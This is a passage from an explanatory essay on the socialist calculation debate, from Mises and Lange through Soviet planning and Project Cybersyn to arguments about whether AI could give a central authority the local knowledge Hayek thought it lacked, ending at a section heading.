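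The Italian economist Enrico Barone had published a partial answer in 1908. He imagined a Ministry of Production that assigns each good an "equivalent", which is a price under another name. If a good's equivalent is higher than the cost of making it, the ministry makes more until the two are equal. Barone showed that this gives as many equations as unknowns, and that the same equations describe free competition.

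Goods can have definite relative values even if nobody trades them. If one more hour on a lathe would let a factory make two more pumps, that hour is worth two pumps. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a practical way to calculate such values, now called shadow prices, as part of linear programming. Mises allowed that a state might value a machine by asking what it would lose without it, though he denied that it could turn the answer into a money price. Kantorovich's method suggests that Mises was wrong to think only private ownership could supply a common unit of value. But the method still requires data and someone to do the calculations.

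### Lange's planning board

Hayek doubted both. In his 1935 essay *Present State of the Debate*, he argued that a planner would have to treat almost every machine as a separate good, because its usefulness depends on its wear and location. An advanced economy would then have at least hundreds of thousands of goods, with an equation for each. Nobody could solve these equations in a lifetime, and the planner would need a new solution every time something changed.

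Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 and 1937 that nobody has to solve the equations on paper. In his scheme, a central planning board announces a price for every means of production. Managers of state firms treat these prices as fixed, use the cheapest methods they can find, and expand output until the last unit costs as much as it sells for. The board then raises the price of any good for which demand exceeds supply and lowers the price when supply exceeds demand. The socialist economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted at length in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), recalled that the board would lower the price of bricks if they piled up in warehouses and raise it if they ran out.

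The board does not need to know why builders want more bricks, because it works by feedback, like the city that adjusts its bridge toll after each morning's traffic. It also governs more than it rules, because it sets prices and a rule for managers but lets them decide the quantities. Heilbroner remembered that economists of his generation thought Lange had won the argument.

Hayek had already criticized trial and error in his 1935 essay. He argued that changing one price makes hundreds of other changes necessary, and that the board would have to make them as often as a market does, every day and every hour. In 1940 he added that many goods are not standard enough to have a common price. The board can detect a surplus or shortage of bricks by counting stock, but it can't do this for a turbine built to order for one power station, because the turbine never sits in a warehouse.

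Lange's scheme has another gap. It assumes that the price changes would settle down, but they might overshoot repeatedly, as some real markets do. Lange acknowledged this nearly thirty years later in *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, after his death. No country has run its economy this way, so there is no direct evidence about how the board would have coped.

### The man on the spot

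In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek moved the argument from equations to the data they require. He argued that these data exist only as *dispersed knowledge*, meaning knowledge of particular circumstances that is spread over many people, none of whom has all of it. Economists who write down the equations assume that somebody has the data.

Hayek gave everyday examples of the knowledge that planners lacked. A shipper makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent knows which houses are available this week. Somebody in a factory knows that a machine stands idle on certain days. This knowledge isn't scientific, and much of it is out of date within days, but ignoring it wastes a great deal. A central office works from statistics, which statisticians produce by grouping together things that differ in place and quality. The differences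 they leave out may matter for a decision. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

That person knows too little about the rest of the economy, however, and prices supply the missing information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and thousands of firms that use tin begin to save it or switch to something else. Few of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to. The makers of substitutes then face more demand and adjust in turn. Hayek saw the price system as a way of sending each person the little information they need.

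Prices often work less well than the example suggests. Mises had pointed out that a company planning a waterworks would leave the beauty of a spoiled waterfall out of its accounts, except for any loss of tourists. The same goes for smoke and noise. Lange added that today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, since investment changes the conditions that determine them. People wanted television sets only after somebody had built a television industry. These are reasons for a government to correct prices or plan certain investments, but they don't show that it could replace the shipper.

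### Three claims about knowledge

The critics of planning made three claims that readers often treat as one. They argued that the calculations are too large, that the facts cannot reach the centre in time, and that some of the facts do not exist until people act. More computing power affects each of these problems differently.

The amount of arithmetic is the easiest part to check. Solving n linear equations by the standard method takes about ⅔n³ arithmetic steps. For 500,000 goods this is roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, which would take a clerk doing one step a second more than two billion years. In his late essay, Lange wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. If he meant a problem of this size, he was far too optimistic. The fastest computer of the day did about three million steps a second and would have needed nearly 900 years.

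Most goods use only a few others directly, though, so a computer can use a much shorter method, starting from a guess and repeatedly improving it. If each good needs 100 inputs, thirty rounds take about three billion steps, which a modern laptop can do in seconds. A real plan is harder because planners must also choose between methods of production, and doubling a factory's inputs doesn't always double its output. Lange himself accepted that some economic problems would be beyond any computer. Still, the length of the calculation is no longer a strong argument against planning.

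Some economists think this settles the debate. Duncan Foley, as Boettke and colleagues report, finds it ironic that Alan Turing and others were laying the foundations of computing at about the time Mises was writing. Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, object that Foley treats the economy as a mathematical problem with the data already supplied. They are right that a faster computer does not supply the data. But Hayek did say in 1935 that there were too many equations to solve, and Foley has the stronger argument on that point.

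Computers can deliver information faster, but only if somebody has recorded it. A network can bring stock figures to the capital every hour instead of every quarter, but it can't report an idle machine that nobody has logged or a difference in quality that the form has no box for. Some of what people know is also *tacit knowledge*, which they can use but can't fully put into words. In 1935, Hayek gave the example of engineers, much of whose knowledge is a technique for finding solutions quickly when circumstances change. An engineer can't send the ministry a list of these solutions in advance because she hasn't worked most of them out yet.

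Some facts come into being only when people act and compete. Hayek discussed them in a 1968 lecture at Kiel, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He argued that nobody would hold a race or an examination if everyone knew beforehand who would do best. In the same way, firms find out which product customers prefer, or which process is cheapest, by trying to outdo one another. A computer, however powerful, cannot extract these facts from records made before the firms try, though it may help planners guess them.

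A central authority could still organise the attempts. Hayek's own list of useful contests includes the award of government contracts. The Soviet government had rival design bureaus work on fighter aircraft and chose between their prototypes. It had to pay for several aircraft to get one, but it learned something no planner could have calculated. Hayek's argument applies most strongly to a central authority that tries to decide the results in advance.

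### How Gosplan balanced the economy

Soviet planners worked for decades without solving the full set of equations or relying on competition to discover the facts. Gosplan, the state planning agency, was founded in 1921, and the first five-year plan began in 1928, but the annual plan mattered more to factories. The Communist Party's leaders chose the priorities, Gosplan turned them into provisional targets, and ministries divided the targets among their enterprises. The enterprises then reported what materials they would need, and Gosplan drew up a *material balance* for each important product, listing where it would come from and where it would go.

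An invented balance for steel shows the method:

| Sources | Million tonnes | Uses | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 18 | Machine building | 9 |
| Opening stocks | 1 | Construction | 6 |
| Imports | 1 | Defence | 4 |
| | | Closing stocks | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **Total** | **21** |

If a plan is a million tonnes short of steel, ordering the mills to produce more upsets other balances. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and that mining a tonne of coal wears out 0.2 tonnes of steel equipment. An extra 100 tonnes of steel for tanks then takes 50 tonnes of coal. Mining that coal wears out 10 tonnes of steel, which takes another 5 tonnes of coal to replace, and so on. In total, the planner needs to order about 111 tonnes of steel and 56 of coal. A planner who orders only 100 and 50 leaves the tank factories 10 tonnes of steel short.

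Gosplan tracked thousands of products with paper records, so it could not follow such chains to the end. The economist Herbert Levine, who studied the procedure in the 1950s, found that planners mostly avoided starting them. They assumed that factories would get by with less steel per machine, or they cut supplies to low-priority users, usually makers of consumer goods. Both methods balanced the plan on paper, but if the assumed savings failed to appear, a factory ran out of steel.

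Gosplan also tracked only a small part of what the economy made. In the later Soviet period it drew up roughly 2,000 balances, while the state supply agency handled perhaps 15,000 and the ministries some 50,000. Alec Nove, a British historian of the Soviet economy, put the number of distinct products at about 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of shoe separately. Even the ministries' balances therefore covered an average of 240 products each. A plan could provide enough tons of pipe but not the diameter a gas field needed.

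In practice officials kept changing the plan. It often reached enterprises after the year had begun, and ministries then altered the targets, sometimes several times. Eugène Zaleski, who compared Soviet plans with their results, concluded in 1980 that the single coherent national plan was a myth. He found a multitude of plans that officials revised all the time and fitted together only after work had started. Factories also employed *tolkachi*, or "pushers", who travelled around to find missing parts and arrange swaps. The pushers' trade, like that of Hayek's shipper, depended on knowing who had what this week. (Managers also misreported what they had, which is a separate problem from the planners' lack of time and detail.)

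### What the planners achieved

Even so, the Soviet Union industrialised fast. Steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940, and electricity output grew roughly tenfold. After the German invasion of 1941, the authorities moved more than 1,500 large factories east within months. In 1942 the country built more than twice as many tanks as Germany, with less than a third of the steel. Allied aid helped, especially with trucks and food.

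These successes came where the gaps in the planners' knowledge mattered least. The leaders had a few overriding targets, such as steel, electricity and tanks, which officials could measure. The rest of the economy could absorb the mistakes. Much of the technical knowledge already existed abroad. American engineers helped to design many of the early plants, and the giant steelworks at Magnitogorsk was modelled on one at Gary, Indiana. Market economies also turned to direct allocation when one goal outranked the rest. From 1943 the United States government rationed steel, copper and aluminium among its war industries.

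Mistakes such as seizing grain and forcing farms to merge led to the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed more than five million people. The methods of the 1930s worked badly later, when Soviet leaders wanted better consumer goods and new technology as well as more steel. By Western estimates, economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1950s to around 2% in the early 1980s.

The Soviet record supports Mises less clearly than Heilbroner suggested in 1990, when he decided that Mises had been right after all. Mises had written that a socialist economy could only grope in the dark, yet the Soviet economy functioned for some sixty years. His defenders reply that its planners could look up world prices and copy foreign methods, which is fair but makes his claim harder to test. The Soviet slowdown doesn't settle the question either, because poor incentives, heavy military spending and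 the end of the supply of spare farm labour may all have contributed to it, and one country's history can't separate their effects from those of a lack of knowledge.

### Feedback in Chile

In 1971 the Chilean government tried to direct industry with much less detail at the centre. Salvador Allende's administration was nationalising firms faster than it could find people to manage them. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, sought help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied Ashby's law of requisite variety to management. Under Beer's plan, which became Project Cybersyn, factories would deal with most disturbances themselves and the centre would be told only about those they failed to handle.

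Each factory was to send a few figures a day, such as output, stocks of materials and absences. A computer in Santiago compared them with their expected range. If a figure fell outside its range, the factory's own managers got the first alert and had an agreed time to fix the problem. The alert went up a level only if they failed, and then up another if necessary. Nobody had to work out a complete plan or set a price for every good.

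The team built a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages by wire between factories and the capital, and statistical software that checked the daily figures. It also built an economic simulator, which remained experimental, and a futuristic operations room with seven swivel chairs, finished as a prototype around the end of 1972. According to the historian Eden Medina, by May 1973 the system included, at least to some degree, about 27% of the nationalised firms, and these firms earned half of the sector's revenue.

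The telex network had its main test earlier, in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government, joined by shopkeepers and professionals. Flores set up a command centre, and officials around the country reported by telex which roads were open, where goods were running short and which trucks were free. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. The government kept essential supplies moving with about 200 trucks driven by its supporters, while the strike idled tens of thousands of others.

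This is evidence that a centre can gather and use fleeting local facts, at least when it concentrates on a few urgent needs. We can learn almost nothing from it about the rest of Cybersyn, because people wrote the messages and other people decided what to do about them, while the software played little part and the operations room did not yet exist. The network also didn't end the strike, which stopped in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. Meanwhile, the economy was developing severe inflation and shortages, which tracking factory output could not have fixed. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could compare connected factories with unconnected ones.

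### Making a society legible

The factories in Beer's system could report only what it recorded as numbers. Every central authority faces this restriction, and one way to deal with it is to change the society until the available numbers describe it well. James Scott, an American political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that states tend to do this. He called a society *legible* if officials can understand it from a distance through maps, registers and standard units. States need some legibility to tax, conscript or vaccinate anyone.

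His model case is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests would yield. They cared about timber and firewood, so their tables left out the berries, fodder, medicinal plants and game that villagers took from the same woods. To estimate the timber, foresters sorted trees into size classes, marked each class with nails of a different colour and counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees they had marked. Mathematicians worked out the volume of wood in a standard tree of each class.

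Foresters then cleared the mixed woodland and planted Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows, to grow forests that fitted the tables. A forest like this is easy to count, fell and sell, and a crew can manage it with a few general instructions. The first generation of trees, which took about eighty years to mature, did very well. The second grew badly, and in some places output fell by 20 to 30%. The first crop had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Without the undergrowth and the variety of species, the soil deteriorated, and the forest was more vulnerable to storms and to insects that attack spruce. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what their predecessors had removed.

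The foresters had accurate figures for what they measured, but they did not know what the rest of the forest did for the timber. Simplifying the forest destroyed those other parts before the foresters learned that they needed them. The long delay before the damage showed made things worse, because the results seemed to confirm the method for eighty years.

Scott saw the same pattern in Soviet agriculture. Before 1929 the state faced some 25 million peasant households, whose harvests it could hardly estimate, let alone seize. By the late 1930s it dealt with about 240,000 collective farms, each with a recorded sown area and delivery quota. This system succeeded in extracting grain but did badly at growing food for decades, partly because orders from a distant office replaced the peasants' knowledge of their own fields. Scott calls such practical knowledge *mētis*, from the Greek, and it overlaps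 with Hayek's knowledge of time and place.

The main criticism of Scott is that he chose his cases because they failed, so they can't show how often simplification leads to disaster. States also simplified society when they introduced censuses, street addresses, land registers and vaccination records, and most of these did far more good than harm. Scott partly anticipated this criticism. He wrote that the worst cases combine legibility with an exaggerated faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. But the damage may then come mostly from unchecked power, since a democratic government with the same registers would hear from the farmers before they starved.

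The economist Brad DeLong complained that Scott had rediscovered Hayek's argument without drawing Hayek's conclusion in favour of markets. Scott didn't draw it because he thought that large companies eliminate local variety as thoroughly as states do. A timber firm that buys only spruce, for example, gives landowners a strong reason to plant uniform rows of spruce.

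## Would AI give a central authority the knowledge it needs?

Large companies can now learn a great deal about each of their sites without making the sites alike. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Arkansas, so that head office could follow sales of every item in every store in real time. A local shopkeeper may once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that systems like Walmart's can let the executive know better than the shopkeeper, and that AI could give central offices much of the knowledge that Hayek thought they could not have.

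The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from the principle that a decision and the knowledge it needs belong in the same place. Hayek wanted to leave the decision to the man on the spot, because he thought much of what this man knows could not be passed on to a central authority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that AI may make it possible to pass that knowledge on. Text recognition makes old paper records searchable. Machine learning finds patterns that no person had noticed, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. AI systems can also learn from recordings of skilled people at work, picking up some of the tacit knowledge that those people could not have written down.

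There is some evidence for this last claim. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers, a minority of whom received an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15% on average. Beginners gained most and the most skilled workers gained little, as one would expect if the assistant had learned the experts' habits and was passing them on. The study shows that some tacit knowledge can be passed on, but not that it has to go to a central authority, since the recipients were other support workers who still dealt with the customers themselves.

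### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model to work out how decision-making changes once knowledge can be transferred. In the simplest version, a headquarters deals with two managers who each run a local café. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns her own. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so a manager will put effort into learning her neighbourhood's tastes only if she expects to keep part of the gain. The three later divide their income according to what each contributes.

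Two numbers describe the business. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters runs both cafés together. If λ is 1.8, her effort becomes 80% more valuable. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

Income is divided by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it would add on arrival, across all the orders in which the parties could arrive. Suppose that some extra effort by a manager is worth v when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. In one of the six possible orders, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In three, she arrives before headquarters. In the other two, she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference.

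If headquarters owns both cafés, her effort earns her λv/6 from the first case and nothing from the second, because a manager without a café has nothing to sell. If she owns her café, she gets v/6 from the first case and αv/2 from the second. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so central ownership produces the larger total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, the coordination gain has to exceed 1.6.

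The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is only 1.5, it does not follow that the managers should own the cafés, because headquarters' investment, in a brand or a supply chain for example, might be valuable enough to make central ownership better.

The model represents Hayek's case as a restriction on what headquarters can own. If a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood cannot leave her head, and the ovens are worthless without it, headquarters gains nothing from owning an absent manager's ovens, so the coordination gain disappears from the comparison. The manager still loses her fallback if she doesn't own the café, so local ownership is always better. AI changes this result only by making the knowledge transferable, which brings back the original condition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI will do this, and their model works out the consequences for ownership without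 providing evidence for the assumption.

### How much can headquarters handle?

A head office that receives everything its managers know may still be unable to deal with it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N managers and let K stand for the number of cafés that headquarters can coordinate at once. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

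Suppose there are 100 cafés, α is 0.2 and λ is 1.8. If headquarters can handle 50 cafés, the threshold is about 2.4 and the condition fails. If it can handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2 and the condition holds. The condition starts to hold when headquarters can handle 67. Only the capacity of headquarters, K, changes in this example. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because language models can take in thousands of pages at a time, search large databases and work much faster than people.

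The formula probably makes a small head office look worse than it is. It compares only two arrangements: headquarters owns every café or none. A real chain that could coordinate 50 cafés might own those and license its name to the other 50. In the model, the manager of a neglected company-owned café also has little reason to make an effort, whereas a sensible head office would let her run it herself. λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or a hundred, although real gains might grow or tail off as the number rises.

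Applying the result to a state is a much larger step. The model is about which pattern of ownership is efficient. Its parties choose that pattern together and agree on what they want to increase, and a manager who owns her café can leave with it. Citizens disagree about what their government should increase, and most can't easily leave. A café chain also buys flour and hires staff at prices set by outside markets. Mises thought state firms had been helped in the same way by the private firms around them. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, has "quibbles with the leap" from the model to conclusions about Hayek and command economies, though he leaves the question to specialists.

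### What happened in retail

In the 1980s, long before modern AI, the headquarters of the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ruled its shops, in the sense used here, by taking most decisions away from them. Co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. The software based these orders on forecasts of customer traffic that it updated during the day.

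Walmart went further with a far larger range of goods. From 1991 its Retail Link system generated a separate restocking order for each store and shared sales data with suppliers. Central managers, each responsible for one category of goods, decided what every store would stock and how much. So a headquarters can use detailed local data to give each site different orders, which Gosplan never managed.

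Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that American retailing has become more concentrated. The four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Across the private sector, the average share of an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Several studies link rising concentration to spending on information technology.

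These figures fit the model, but they measure sales, not who makes the decisions. A chain can grow and still let its managers choose what to stock. Cheap imports, mergers and out-of-town superstores also helped large retailers, so computers can't be credited with the whole rise in concentration. Nearly all of the rise came before businesses had language models, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends need not continue as AI improves. Their one example of a language model in charge of a business is a small shop that Anthropic, an AI company, handed over to one of its models in 2025. The shop made no profit, but that is weak evidence about later models.

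### Why some decisions may stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several conditions that could keep decisions away from the centre even if AI becomes very capable. One is that there is little data on rare cases. A system trained on millions of medical scans learns the common diseases well but may have been given almost no examples of an unusual one, which an experienced radiologist might recognise. Unusual tastes are hard to learn for the same reason. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink as systems gather more data and learn to generalise from fewer examples.

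Communication delays will remain a problem for longer, because no signal travels faster than light. A rover on Mars has to steer itself around a rock, since instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. Trading firms run their programs on computers next to the exchange's to save milliseconds. But this limit hardly matters for most social decisions, such as setting housing policy, because a signal can cross a country in a fraction of a second.

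Unforeseen events could matter more. No contract or program can list everything that might happen, so whoever is present when something unexpected occurs may need authority to act. AI agents face the same problem and may add to it, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines themselves multiply the contingencies somebody has to consider. In the café example, doubling headquarters' capacity from 50 to 100 reduced the threshold from 2.4 to 1.2. If the same technology also doubles the number of units to coordinate, from 100 to 200, the threshold returns to 2.4. AI may therefore not improve a central authority's position in a society whose members use AI too.

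AI may also make the members better at managing alone. Goldfarb points out that in a franchise much of the tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply for example, is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, it can spread beyond headquarters, and an independent restaurant could then forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does. In the model this raises α. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the threshold for 100 cafés is about 1.9 even when headquarters can coordinate all of them, so a coordination gain of 1.8 no longer meets the condition.

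The direction of the effect therefore depends on who gets the technology. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But access to a chatbot doesn't give a restaurant owner Walmart's sales records. If the advantage comes from data that only the centre holds, AI could spread to everyone and still favour the centre.

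### Can a planner discover what competition discovers?

Economists of the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek, argue that AI could not supply the knowledge a planner lacks. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, apply Hayek's account of competition as a discovery procedure to modern computing, and add that the relevant knowledge emerges only when people exchange property. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Markets and Machines* makes the same point about lithium, arguing that the knowledge contained in its price would not exist without competing bids from buyers.

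Two other papers from 2023 add to the case. Karras Lambert and Tate Fegley criticise computerised planning in *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*. In a later exchange, they and their allies stressed that choosing among feasible production methods does not reveal how much consumers value the products. In *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, Steven Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel argue that private owners have reason both to invest and to be careful, because they lose money if a new idea fails and profit if it works.

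In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) argue that planners can discover more than Austrian economists allow. Boettke and Candela had argued that the real economic problem is to sort the methods worth using from the many that are technically possible. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that linear programming does this sorting.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that a town's bakeries have 200 hours of labour and 150 kilograms of fuel, and that they know three ways to make a batch of bread:

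| Method | Labour per batch | Fuel per batch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 hours | 1 kg |
| B | 1 hour | 2 kg |
| C | 2.5 hours | 1.8 kg |

The best plan makes 50 batches by method A, 50 by method B and none by method C, even though C takes less labour than A and less fuel than B. The calculation also gives each resource a shadow price, which is the extra output that one more unit would allow. This is 0.2 batches for an hour of labour and 0.4 for a kilogram of fuel. At these values, a batch made by method C uses labour and fuel that could have made 1.22 batches. The planner has learned that C is wasteful without anybody buying or selling labour or fuel.

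Shadow prices can also guide people who know something the planner does not. If a baker thinks of a fourth method that takes 2 hours and 1 kilogram, she can work out that these inputs are worth only 0.8 of a batch, so the method is worth adopting. Dapprich and Greenwood argue that shadow prices could let local producers combine their own knowledge with information about scarcity elsewhere, as market prices do.

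For consumer goods, the scheme keeps something close to a market. People receive tokens that they can spend but not pass on, and the planners adjust token prices by trial and error, as Lange's board would have done for bricks. They then raise the production target for apples, for example, if the token price is higher than the shadow cost of growing them. The scheme relies on recent demand being a good guide to near-future demand, though its supporters suggest that machine learning could improve the forecast.

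The calculation yields facts about costs that nobody had beforehand, which answers the claim that more computing is irrelevant. But this doesn't show that the scheme would work. The baker's method enters the plan only if she looks for it and reports it, and shadow prices alone give her no reason to do either. Dapprich and Greenwood concede that the proposals barely address incentives, and suggest rewarding innovators with extra consumer goods. They also concede that Dapprich's model plans for whole sectors, not individual firms, although Hayek's examples are about decisions within firms.

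The writer Evgeny Morozov argues in *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* (2019) that digital "feedback infrastructure" could discover some things better than prices do. Online shops already show different designs to different customers and learn within hours which one they prefer, which no record could have shown before the test. A central authority could run such tests too. But changing a web page costs almost nothing, while finding out which of two kinds of steelworks is better requires building both.

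### How long would a plan take to compute?

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates the size of the calculation. The best general methods he knew are guaranteed to solve a linear programming problem in a time that grows roughly as n³·⁵, where n is the number of variables. Good commercial software in 2012 could handle about 12 million variables on a desktop computer in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously reduced to one second.

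Nove counted about 12 million Soviet products, but a plan must also account for where each one is. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With 1,000 locations, the planner has 12 billion variables. Solving for a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long, so a calculation that took one second would take roughly a thousand years. Shalizi estimated that computers would need about 35 doublings in speed, or half a century of progress, to do the larger calculation in a second.

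Planners can wait longer than a second for an answer, however, and they wouldn't use a desktop. A desktop of 2012 could do about 10¹¹ arithmetic steps per second, so Shalizi's thousand years amount to about 3 × 10²¹ steps. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that ranked as the world's fastest in 2025, can do about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ steps per second and would in theory need half an hour. In practice, such machines often reach only about 1% of their top speed on problems of this type. If we also replace Shalizi's generous one second with a more realistic three minutes, the computation takes about a year. Computing the plan is no longer impossible, but whether it would be quick or too slow depends on details that nobody has tested at this scale.

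Better algorithms may help more than better machines. The n³·⁵ formula describes the worst case, and many real problems take less time. In 2021 researchers at Google published PDLP, a method that avoids the step that takes the most computation in older methods. It can handle problems with billions of entries, though its answers are usually less precise. According to Dapprich and Greenwood, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott projected in 2019 that a supercomputer running his own planning algorithm could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes.

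That projection depends on a growth rate that Cockshott measured in small test economies. He suggests that his algorithm's running time grows as n log n, where n is the number of products. He and Dapprich found that the running time of a standard method grows roughly as n³. Going from 1,000 products to 200 million would multiply the time by about 550,000 at the first rate and by 8 × 10¹⁵ at the second. If the algorithm's running time grew faster than n log n in larger economies, the projected 22 minutes could become centuries.

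Some planning problems remain hard on any computer. Shalizi points out that a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a large fixed cost however few passengers it carries, and that half a flight is useless. Such all-or-nothing choices violate the assumptions of linear programming. A planner deciding whether to run each of 100 air routes faces about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Setting prices instead of quantities doesn't avoid this problem, because computing the right prices is about as hard as computing the plan.

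But markets don't find the best combination either. Fixed costs lead to monopolies and to industries that stay where they happened to start. To do better than a market, a planner would only need a good plan in time, not a perfect one, and airlines already use computers to find good timetables without checking every possibility. The size of the calculation is therefore a reason to doubt that a government could plan every coat in every town, but not that it could plan an electricity grid.

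### Predicting what people will do

To plan for next year, a central authority also needs to know what is likely to happen next year. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that algorithms predict better than people in some tasks with plenty of past cases, such as judging which defendants will fail to appear in court if released on bail. He argues that they struggle where the data don't contain the answer, such as whether two strangers will fall in love, which songs will become hits and when a revolution will break out. These outcomes are hard to predict because people may hide their views, a chance event may change their mood, and they influence one another.

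The Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, isolated the effect of social influence. More than 14,000 people chose from the same 48 unknown songs online. Some saw only the titles. The others, split among eight separate "worlds", also saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another.

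The eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, but small early differences grew into large ones, as they do in chaotic systems. A forecaster who knew the songs and listeners at the start could not have named the right winner in each world, because that knowledge did not distinguish one world from another. Any system could at most give each song a probability of success.

Forecasts about individual lives have also done badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results were published in 2020, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, from a child's birth to age nine, to predict outcomes when the child was fifteen. The data included thousands of variables for each family, but the best models explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and about 5% in some other outcomes. They did little better than a simple formula with four variables.

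These results reflect the methods and data of their time, and language models have since improved at related tasks. In a 2024 study, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions about future events. In October 2025 it reported that the best model tested had an error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. It expected models to catch up around the end of 2026. Much stronger models have come out since those tests, so the 2025 gap does not reliably show what AI can do now.

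Even a model that beat every human forecaster would face the problem of the eight worlds. But it could track which songs were gaining downloads and revise its forecast every minute. A central authority that can respond quickly needs less foresight, just as the city could adjust its bridge toll without a theory of how its drivers behave. Responding quickly helps more with the supply of apples than with decisions a government can't revise every minute, such as where to build a railway.

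### Knowledge of what to aim for

An authority that could predict everything would still need a goal for its plan. Shalizi notes that a computer can choose between plans only if somebody has set the relative value of every product, such as how many towels a nappy is worth. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions in advance, for example three nappies to every towel, and maximising the total, but somebody has to choose those proportions. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in millions of details, many of which would also be choices about whose wants matter more.

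Markets settle these trade-offs by how much people will pay, which gives the wishes of the rich more weight, and they leave out some things people care about. Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that software organisations have no equivalent of the price system for gathering ethical knowledge. A developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it but see this as a technical detail, so a manager who would recognise a privacy problem may never hear about it. An AI with access to both the code and the company's promises to its users might connect the two. The Austrian argument has less force in such cases because a central system has no efficient market to compete with.

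The economist Daron Acemoglu has asked whether Hayek would accept central planning if AI became good enough at it. One case for decentralisation doesn't depend on the answer. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that ordinary people have shared in the gains from new technology mainly when they had enough power to insist on it. Much of that power comes from being needed. A headquarters that has extracted what its managers know can replace them, and a government that had extracted what its citizens know would have less reason to listen to them.

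Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share this concern, warning that centralisation may weaken people's bargaining power and their reasons to acquire skills, and that firms which control both wealth and information could gain political influence. The loss of skills would eventually harm the centre too. The assistant that helped the customer-support workers had learned from the best of them, who gained little from it. If workers stop becoming experts because the assistant gives beginners most of the answers, the company will have fewer good conversations for training the assistant when the products change.

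## What changes when those being directed hide information or adapt?

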